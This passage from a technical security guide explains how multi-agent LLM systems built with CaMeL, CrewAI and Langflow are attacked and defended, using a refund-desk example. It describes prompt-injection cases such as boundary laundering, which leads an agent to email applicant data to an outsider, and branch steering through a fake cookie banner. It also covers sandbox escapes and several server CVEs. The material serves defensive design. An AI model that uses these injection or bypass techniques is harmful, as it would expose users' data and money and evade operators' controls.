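CaMeL protects a single agent, and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* tests what happens when several CaMeL agents work together. An orchestrator had to send a colleague a summary of job applications on Slack. One agent read the applications from a database that contained a hostile instruction, and another sent messages. The instruction did not change the orchestrator's program or the database agent's. But the orchestrator put the summary into its request to the messaging agent, whose privileged model treated the whole request as coming from its user. As a result, the messaging agent's program gained a step that emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

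The paper calls this boundary laundering because untrusted data becomes a trusted instruction when it passes from one agent to the next. By default, CrewAI has the same weakness because it puts earlier tasks' outputs into the next agent's prompt.

The remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each request between agents into two channels. One carries the instruction, and the interpreter rejects it if any part depends on a tool's output. The other carries data as named variables, which the receiving agent's planner can use but not read. CrewAI's delegation tools have no comparable separation, so the receiving model reads both the task and the context.

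On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, averaged over five models, attacks succeeded in 12.9 per cent of cases without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent with CaMeL in each agent, and zero with multi-CaMeL. All the attacks that got past the separate CaMeL agents used boundary laundering. The second channel lowered completion on the maintenance tasks by only about 3 points beyond the drop caused by CaMeL itself. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without either defence, so the benchmark's fixed attacks are probably too weak to show how much the strongest models gain.

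### Checking the plan, and steering it

A plan in the form of a program has another advantage, which is that software can examine it before it runs. CaMeLoT, the extension that Nikolaou and colleagues built, turns CaMeL's program into a finite-state model and checks it against rules in temporal logic. One of them suits the refund desk:

AG(call_send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted))

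AG means "in every state on every path", and "tainted" means the value may come from an untrusted source. If a plan breaks the rule, the planner receives an example path that does so and tries again, up to a set limit.

CaMeLoT can also require something to happen, such as "every incident ticket that the agent opens is later resolved or escalated". Unlike the monitors described earlier, it can reject a plan that lacks the required step, but it can't guarantee that the step will succeed. CaMeL's ordinary checks still handle facts that emerge only during the run, such as who may currently read a shared file.

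Even a sound plan usually has branches, and an attacker may be able to use untrusted text to choose which one runs. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) calls this branch steering. The paper adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. Plans had to cover cookie banners, failed clicks and much else in advance, so they averaged about 40 branches, compared with fewer than 4 on AgentDojo. The system retained at most 57 per cent of the performance of frontier models. No attack could add an action, but a fake cookie banner inside an advertisement triggered the plan's branch for closing banners, and the agent clicked through to an attacker's site.

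The refund desk would have the same problem if its plan included the rule "if the customer reports a lost parcel, refund without a return". Any customer could trigger that refund by reporting a lost parcel. The plan should instead use the carrier's tracking record to determine whether the parcel was lost.

### Tasks that depend on what the agent reads

Some tasks can't have a fixed list of steps. Costa and colleagues define the difference precisely. Let solutions(*d*) be the set of action sequences that solve a task when the stored data is *d*. The task is data independent if

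⋂ solutions(*d*) ≠ ∅, taken over all possible *d*,

that is, if one sequence works whatever the data contains. Forwarding the three newest emails is data independent. Creating a calendar event if one of them asks for a meeting is not, because the right sequence depends on the emails. By the researchers' classification, 20 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks are data dependent.

Xiang and colleagues count only 6 AgentDojo tasks that need replanning or a policy update. The gap is probably due to branches, since a program can include one for a meeting request if its author anticipated it. The refund desk is similar, because its actions depend on the ticket but the developer can list every outcome.

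*Trident* (2026) classifies requests by how much they leave to outside content. "Tell Jane I'll be 15 minutes late" leaves nothing to it. "Take care of what the caterer's email asks for, and pay from the team account" specifies the subject and the account but leaves the actions to the email. "Do what Jane's email says" specifies only where to find the instructions, and no policy can always distinguish the user's wishes from an attacker's in that case. Debugging is similarly open-ended because a programmer can't know in advance which files the agent will have to change.

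Benchmarks with few tasks that require planning along the way make fixed plans look better than they are. All 60 tasks in *AgentDyn* (2026) require it, and CaMeL and other defenses that depend on an initial plan completed far fewer of them. Open tasks are also easier to attack. *AutoDojo* (2026) found that, on two of AgentDyn's three task sets, attacks succeeded in at most 25.4 per cent of cases when the user had fully specified the task, but in up to 77.8 per cent when the user had left the action open. The third set showed no such pattern.

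Trident is designed for requests like the caterer's. Its planner never reads untrusted text, but it may ask a quarantined model questions with a finite set of answers. Code charges each answer to an influence budget of β bits, and charges signals an attacker can trigger, such as a failed query, to a second budget of σ bits. With the trusted inputs and the models' randomness held fixed, an attacker can choose among at most

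2^(β+σ)

observable runs. With both budgets at zero, the attacker can't change the run at all. The proofs have passed the proof checker Lean.

A third model writes the policy from the user's request before the email is opened. In the caterer example, the policy allows one payment of up to $5,000 to a vendor on file, and code takes the account number from the vendor's record. The email can influence which vendor gets paid, but it can't introduce a new bank account. It can still inflate the bill up to the cap, because no trusted record contains the amount. The refund desk is less exposed to this problem because its database contains the price.

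Trident completed 54 to 74 per cent of tasks under attack, depending on the model, on a new benchmark of 45 tasks that require reading untrusted data. On average, it completed more tasks than CaMeL, FIDES or Progent, and no tested attack succeeded when a person reviewed the calls that needed approval. The benchmark comes from the same paper as the defense, so results on other benchmarks will be a better guide to how well Trident works.

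### Flexibility and protection

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents running on current kinds of models can offer reliable guarantees. They advise building agents for one application and combining several of six patterns, each of which gives up some flexibility.

| Pattern | What untrusted data can still affect | What the agent gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector: a model picks from fixed actions and never reads the results | Nothing the model decides | Any use of what it finds |
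| Plan-then-execute | Arguments of planned calls | Steps that depend on results |
| Map-reduce: a separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer | The answer about that document | Tasks that don't divide by document |
| Dual LLM | The contents of variables | A planner that reacts to the text |
| Code-then-execute, as in CaMeL | Values, and which branch runs | Steps nobody foresaw |
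| Context minimization: code removes the user's message before a model writes the reply | Whatever the system extracted from the message | Replies that respond to its wording |

Their closest case to the refund desk is a furniture retailer's customer-service chatbot, where the main danger is the customer's own message. They suggest accepting only requests that resemble those on an approved list, and removing the customer's message before a model writes the reply. The drawback is that the chatbot will turn away some reasonable requests that nobody thought to put on the list.

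### Building this in CrewAI and Langflow

Developers can build much of this for the refund desk with a CrewAI Flow:

1. A Python method takes the ticket number from the program that started the run and looks up the author's orders.
2. A crew that contains only the Reader reads the ticket and returns typed fields for the order, the complaint category and whether the customer wants a refund.
3. Python checks that each value is on its permitted list, and otherwise passes the ticket to a person.
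4. A router compares the order with the database and the approval system, and picks a branch.
5. Python calls the payment function and fills in a fixed email.

In this version, no model decides anything after step 2, and the Payer no longer needs a model. If the shop keeps one, that model's prompt should contain only the checked values. The developer also has to close other routes for ticket text, such as shared memory.

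If the Reader also returns free text, such as the customer's reason, the shop can store it and show it to staff as the customer's words, but no agent with tools should receive it.

In Langflow, a user can place the Reader on its own and send its answer through If-Else components to separate branches. The comparison should be "equals" rather than "contains", because a long answer could contain the right word along with other text. The next agent should receive a fixed text for its branch, because passing on the Reader's full answer would let the ticket's wording through.

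Neither CrewAI nor Langflow appears to label values as they move between agents. Once a CrewAI task's output enters the next prompt, facts from the database and claims from the ticket are part of the same text. Developers therefore have to keep database values and ticket values in separate fields, and treat everything a model wrote after reading the ticket as untrusted. This is manageable with five tools and one path to a payment, but with fifty tools and many paths, someone will probably overlook a path. At that scale, automatic tracking like CaMeL's becomes worth using even though it prevents the system from completing some tasks.

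## Who can change or replace the flow itself

The refund desk's approval rule is a few lines of code in a file, so anyone who can edit the file can delete the rule. Anyone who can run programs on the server may be able to pay refunds without starting the flow. Tool lists, guardrails and hooks limit the agents, but not the people and programs that maintain the desk.

### Permissions of people and permissions of agents

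An agent's permissions determine which tools it can call during a run. A person's permissions determine whether they can run the flow, edit it or share it. Suppose an employee named Ana can edit the refund desk. She may have no right to issue refunds herself, but she can add `issue_refund` to the Reader's tool list, raise the 100-euro limit or switch off Langflow's Policies component. If *E* is the set of agents whose configuration she can edit, she can indirectly use at least

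⋃ perm(*a*), taken over all agents *a* in *E*

At the refund desk, this set contains all five tools, so careful limits on the agents provide little protection if many employees can edit those limits.

Scripts can have such permissions too, through service accounts, which are identities for programs rather than people. A script that redeploys the desk every night needs one. It is dangerous, however, for a developer to give an agent a tool that uses a powerful account. Langflow's *API keys and authentication* explains that an API key has the same privileges as the user who created it. If a superuser (Langflow's name for an administrator) creates the key for one of the Payer's tools, and the tool accepts a wide range of requests, a hostile ticket could lead the Payer to change the flow that restricts the Payer itself. The developer can avoid this by using a key from an account that can do only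 what the tool needs.

### Grants on CrewAI's hosted platform

The open-source CrewAI library has no user accounts, so control over a crew depends on who can change its code and who can log in to its server. CrewAI's hosted platform, where companies deploy crews and Flows as "automations", has its own access control. In CrewAI's *Role-Based Access Control (RBAC)*, a grant combines a principal, a role and a scope:

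(Ana, Automation Editor, refund desk)

The principal is a user, a team or a service account. An agent can't be a principal on this platform, and is instead a resource that people have roles on, like a tool or a stored password. The scope is either one resource or the whole organization, and an organization-wide grant also covers resources created later. If the shop gives a team the editor role on every automation today, the team will also be able to edit a payroll automation created next year.

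CrewAI defines the roles, and customers can't create their own. An operator can run an automation, an editor can also change its settings, and an admin can also share or delete it. Operators can also answer requests for human input. If staff approved refunds through that feature, everyone who could run the refund desk could also approve its refunds. A separate approval system that checks the employee's identity would keep the two jobs separate.

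Permissions add up. If *G*(*p*) is the set of grants that principal *p* holds directly, a user *u* has

access(*u*) = *G*(*u*) ∪ ⋃ *G*(*t*), taken over all teams *t* that *u* belongs to

There are no deny rules, so no grant can remove anything from this set. Suppose Ana moves to another department and the shop wants to stop her from editing the refund desk. She has a direct grant and also belongs to a team of developers.

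| Step | Ana's direct grant | Her team's grant | Can she edit the refund desk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Editor on the refund desk | Editor on every automation | Yes |
| A manager removes the direct grant | None | Editor on every automation | Yes |
| An administrator removes her from the team | None | None | No |

The manager could easily remove only the direct grant. The sharing window for the refund desk also lists the team's access, but only an administrator can change that access, in the organization's settings. If Ana had created the automation, CrewAI would have automatically made her its admin, and that grant would also have to be removed.

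Because there are no deny rules, the shop can block Ana only by taking her off the team or narrowing the role for the whole team. The advantage is that the order of grants never matters, and a reviewer can find everyone with access by listing the grants on the desk and the members of each team.

Anyone with the Identity and Access Admin role can bypass a division of duties among staff, because they can give any role to anyone, including themselves. A service account needs this role even to invite a new employee through the API, so a thief who stole the token from an onboarding script could take full control of the organization. The shop would do better to invite people by hand than to keep such a token on a server.

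Permissions on the automation don't cover every way to change it. Tools, stored settings, model connections and the code repositories that CrewAI deploys from have their own roles. Permission to change the code in a repository comes from its host, outside CrewAI. A review of who can edit the refund desk has to include all of these permissions.

### What the Agent Control Plane's policies cover

The hosted platform also has an Agent Control Plane, where administrators set policies for many automations at once. In July 2026, CrewAI's *Set up the Policies* described only two types of policy, the removal of personal data mentioned earlier and cost alerts. CrewAI planned to add more.

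The cost policy emails up to 50 addresses when an automation's spending on language models passes a threshold, but it checks only periodically and never stops a run. If a hostile ticket sent the refund desk's agents into a loop, they would continue until someone responded to the email or another limit ended the run. Refunds don't count towards the threshold, so a wrong payment of 4,000 euros wouldn't trigger an alert.

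An administrator can limit a policy to automations with certain tools, but the policy then applies only to automations with exactly those tools. A policy for `issue_refund` alone would not cover the refund desk, because the desk has four other tools. An administrator could select all five, but the policy would stop covering the desk as soon as a developer added a sixth. Leaving the tool filter empty avoids this problem. CrewAI also lists the automations that currently match.

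A policy on personal data also replaces an automation's own settings. If the refund desk hides card numbers and home addresses, and a new company-wide policy covers only card numbers, the addresses would become visible again in the desk's records. An employee who can edit policies can therefore weaken a protection that somebody else set up, even without permission to edit the desk itself.

### Langflow as a place where users run code

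Langflow's visual editor includes a code editor, so editing a flow can mean running code on the server. Langflow's *Security* page for version 1.8 warned that Python written in the code editor had full access to the server process, its files and its network. The page described access controls as "designed for usability, not security enforcement" and left operators to isolate users from one another. Langflow still had the same warning in June 2026.

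If the server holds the password for the payment service, someone with that much access can run code that reads the password and sends a payment directly, bypassing the refund desk's rules.

Later versions restrict more by default, though not through roles. Langflow's *Authorization* lists three built-in roles named viewer, developer and admin, but they have no effect unless the operator installs an authorization plugin. Without one, the authorization layer allows every signed-in user to perform every action, even if the authorization setting is on. The interface for assigning roles still works, so an administrator could make a trainee a viewer, see a confirmation, and not realize that the role restricts nothing.

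Ownership still partly separates users. An ordinary user can't use an API key to reach another user's flows. When a signed-in colleague runs a flow that its owner has shared, Langflow uses the colleague's stored passwords and files rather than the owner's. This follows the rule from the delegation section that the requester's permissions apply, and it keeps a shared flow from becoming a confused deputy for its owner. Ending the share prevents new runs but doesn't stop one in progress.

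Since version 1.13, official Langflow packages have required users to sign in by default. Operators should still check the server's old settings, because automatic login, if it is still on there, overrides the new default and makes every visitor to the editor a superuser. Turning it off doesn't cancel the sessions and API keys that Langflow has already issued.

### Changing a flow for a single run

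A program that starts a Langflow flow through the API can also alter it without editing it, by sending "tweaks" that override a component's settings for that run. According to Langflow's *Restrict API tweaks*, a caller can by default change almost any field, although code and other privileged settings stay blocked.

At the refund desk, a web form might start the flow for each new ticket. If the form's API key leaked, anyone who obtained it might be able to rewrite the Checker's instructions or change the text that an If-Else component looks for. The saved flow would look the same, so a reviewer who inspected only the canvas would find nothing wrong.

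An operator can set the policy to `declared`, which restricts tweaks to fields that the flow's author has marked. But if the author hasn't marked any, Langflow uses the permissive default. The refund desk needs no tweaks, so the best setting is `off`, which lets a caller send only the chat message and a session number.

### The governance policy

In Langflow 1.13, superusers can set a governance policy that bans components, models and connections to other services across the server. If they ban the component that runs Python, no one, including superusers, can save a flow that contains it or run one saved earlier. Langflow's *Catalog and model policy* also gives the example of blocking file deletion in Google Drive while still allowing search.

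The policy restricts nothing until a superuser writes one. It combines lists of banned items with lists of approved ones, and an empty list of either kind imposes no restriction. An administrator who empties the list of approved model providers to block them all therefore allows them all. Each update also replaces the old list instead of adding to it. If the shop has banned the Python component and someone later sends a ban list with only a new item, Python becomes available again. Langflow keeps a revision history from which an administrator can restore the earlier list.

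A ban like this limits the components anyone on the server can build with, which is useful when many people build flows. It doesn't determine which agent gets a permitted component or whether a refund needs approval.

### Custom code and sandboxes

Since Langflow 1.13.2, only superusers can write component code by default. Ordinary users can still use the built-in components, except those that run code. Langflow's *Block custom components* also describes a stricter setting that makes the server ignore component code saved in a flow and run its own copy instead, so code hidden in an imported flow never runs. Langflow labels the setting beta and advises operators not to rely on it alone.

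A sandbox can't replace these settings, because the server runs custom component code outside Langflow's optional sandbox while it builds the flow. The sandbox covers the components that run Python later, during the flow, and is off by default. When an operator turns on the built-in version, code runs in a small virtual machine, and Langflow's *Sandbox backends* specifies that the run fails if the virtual machine is unavailable. CrewAI's former code interpreter did the opposite, with consequences described below.

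### Audit logs

Langflow has two audit logs, both off by default. One, added in version 1.13, records attempted changes to flows and projects, who attempted them and whether they succeeded. For the refund desk, this log could show that Ana removed the approval check, and when. The other records access decisions and changes to users, teams and roles. Langflow deletes entries in this second log after 90 days unless the operator changes the limit, and may lose some when the server is busy. A stricter mode makes each request wait until the log has stored its entry.

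Logs record changes but don't prevent them, and a person who can run code on the server might be able to delete entries, since that code can reach the database. So the shop should copy the logs to another system and have someone check them for changes to the refund desk, ideally with an automatic alert.

### Flaws that bypass the agents

The settings above work only if the server enforces them. Several Langflow flaws caused that enforcement to fail, and most of them let an attacker run code without misleading any model.

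| Flaw | Missing check | What the attacker needed | Made public | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-3248 | Has the sender signed in? | Network access to the server | April 2025 | 1.3.0 |
| CVE-2025-34291 | Which website sent the request? | A signed-in user who opened a malicious page | December 2025 | After 1.6.9 |
| CVE-2026-33017 | May this visitor supply the flow? | Access to a public flow | March 2026 | 1.9.0 |
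| CVE-2026-34046 | Does the user own this flow? | Any account | 2026 | 1.5.1 |
| CVE-2026-13448 | Can this component run code? | Access to a public flow | July 2026 | 1.10.2 |
| CVE-2026-19298 | Is the user a superuser? | An account that owned a flow | August 2026 | 1.11.3 |

CVE-2025-3248 was a flaw in the Langflow feature that checked whether a custom component's code was valid. The server could run the code while checking it, and Obsidian Security notes that versions before 1.3.0 accepted code from anyone, without a login. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on 5 May 2025.

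CVE-2025-34291 let a malicious website use a signed-in Langflow user's session to take over the account and then run code. CISA added it to the same list in 2026. A related default was still in place in December 2026: Langflow accepted requests with login details from any website unless the operator listed the permitted ones. The refund desk's operator should list only the shop's own addresses.

CVE-2026-33017 let an attacker replace the flow itself. Langflow can publish a flow at a link that visitors can open without signing in. The server was supposed to run the owner's saved flow, but it also accepted a flow supplied by the visitor, including its code. The project disclosed the flaw on 17 March 2026, and attackers were exploiting it within about a day, so monthly updates would have been too slow. CISA listed it on 25 March.

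Public flows had two more security flaws that year. OSV's *CVE-2026-48519* (2026), an entry in an open vulnerability database, describes one that let strangers run code. Langflow fixed it in version 1.9.2. The next flaw came from an incomplete list of forbidden components. *CVE-2026-13448* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, explains that the list omitted several kinds of agent that can run code.

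Langflow's current rule for public flows is safer because it is an allowlist. The server runs its own copy of each component it knows and refuses all others, so it blocks any component that everyone overlooked. But one setting, meant to allow custom components in public flows, turns off this protection for every component in them.

According to the US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-34046 Detail*, any signed-in Langflow user could read, change or delete any other user's flows, including passwords stored in them. Someone in marketing with an account could have removed the refund desk's approval step. The flaw applied when logins were on, so operators who had followed the advice to require them were still exposed.

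CVE-2026-19298 let users bypass the setting that reserves custom code for superusers. IBM's *Langflow is vulnerable to remote code execution due to authorization policy bypass* (2026) reports that the server checked the setting when a user created a component in the usual way, but not when the user submitted a flow that already contained custom code. An operator who tested the setting only by creating a component in the usual way would have seen the server correctly refuse.

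None of these six attacks depends on what an agent reads. An attacker who runs code on the server doesn't have to call `issue_refund` through the framework, so tool lists, sequence rules, hooks and the model's resistance to prompt injection don't apply. The relevant defenses are installing software updates promptly and tightly controlling who can reach the server.

### Flaws that start from a prompt

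The four CrewAI flaws published in March 2026, by contrast, require the attacker to influence an agent first. The CERT Coordination Center's *CrewAI contains multiple vulnerabilities including SSRF, RCE and local file read* (2026) describes an attack on an agent that has CrewAI's code interpreter. Manipulated text from a user or a document leads the agent to use its tools in ways that the tools should have blocked.

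Two of the flaws, CVE-2026-2275 and CVE-2026-2287, concerned where the agent's code ran. The interpreter was supposed to use Docker, which isolates programs in containers. If Docker was unavailable, for example because the service had stopped, the interpreter switched to a weaker sandbox, which code could escape to gain access to the server. The other two flaws were missing checks on arguments. A tool for loading JSON files accepted any path on the server (CVE-2026-2285), and search tools accepted addresses inside the company's network (CVE-2026-2286). Together they could expose passwords and other credentials.

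CrewAI received the reporter's findings on 5 January 2026. The center's note, published on 30 March, mentions no real attacks. CrewAI said on 20 May that current releases fix all four flaws. It had removed the interpreter and added shared checks of file paths and web addresses to more than 20 tools. Developers can turn off the path checks with a single environment variable, so anyone who can edit a crew's environment variables can bring back part of the problem.

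Rules for agents do help against this kind of flaw. No agent at the refund desk has a code interpreter, so a ticket couldn't have started the attack that the center describes. If a crew needed one, the developer could give it to an agent that never reads strangers' text. Langflow has had a similar flaw. Its built-in assistant, which writes components for users, ran the model's code on the server while checking it, so anyone who could influence the model's output might have been able to run their own code there.

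### Keeping the payment rule off the agents' server

Patches close known flaws, but the shop also needs to limit what an attacker could gain from the next one. Langflow advises companies that host flows for others to give each customer their own process, storage and database, and a restricted network. The shop can separate the parts of its refund desk in the same way. The server that runs the agents shouldn't share a machine or a database account with the payroll system, and it shouldn't be reachable from the open internet.

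The most valuable separation is between the agents and the code that issues refunds. In the simplest design, `issue_refund` runs on the agents' server, checks the approval and calls the payment service with a stored password. An attacker who can run code there can take the password and skip the check. The alternative is to run a small refund service on another machine, with its own copy of the rule and its own access to approvals. The agents' server then holds only a password for requesting refunds.

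| What the attacker controls | Rule and payment password on the agents' server | Rule and payment password in a separate service |
|---|---|---|
| The Payer's model | The rule blocks unapproved refunds over 100 euros | The rule blocks them |
| The flow's configuration | Can remove the rule or go around it | The rule blocks them |
| The agents' server | Can send any payment | The rule blocks them |
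| The refund service | Not applicable | Can send any payment |

An attacker on the agents' server could still read customers' tickets and request refunds of up to 100 euros, which need no approval. The refund service can reduce the loss from such refunds by applying the rest of the argument rule, such as checking the price of the order, and by paying only into the account on file. It should also have different administrators from the agents' server, because someone who can edit both could change the rule in the refund service and send the request from the agents' server.
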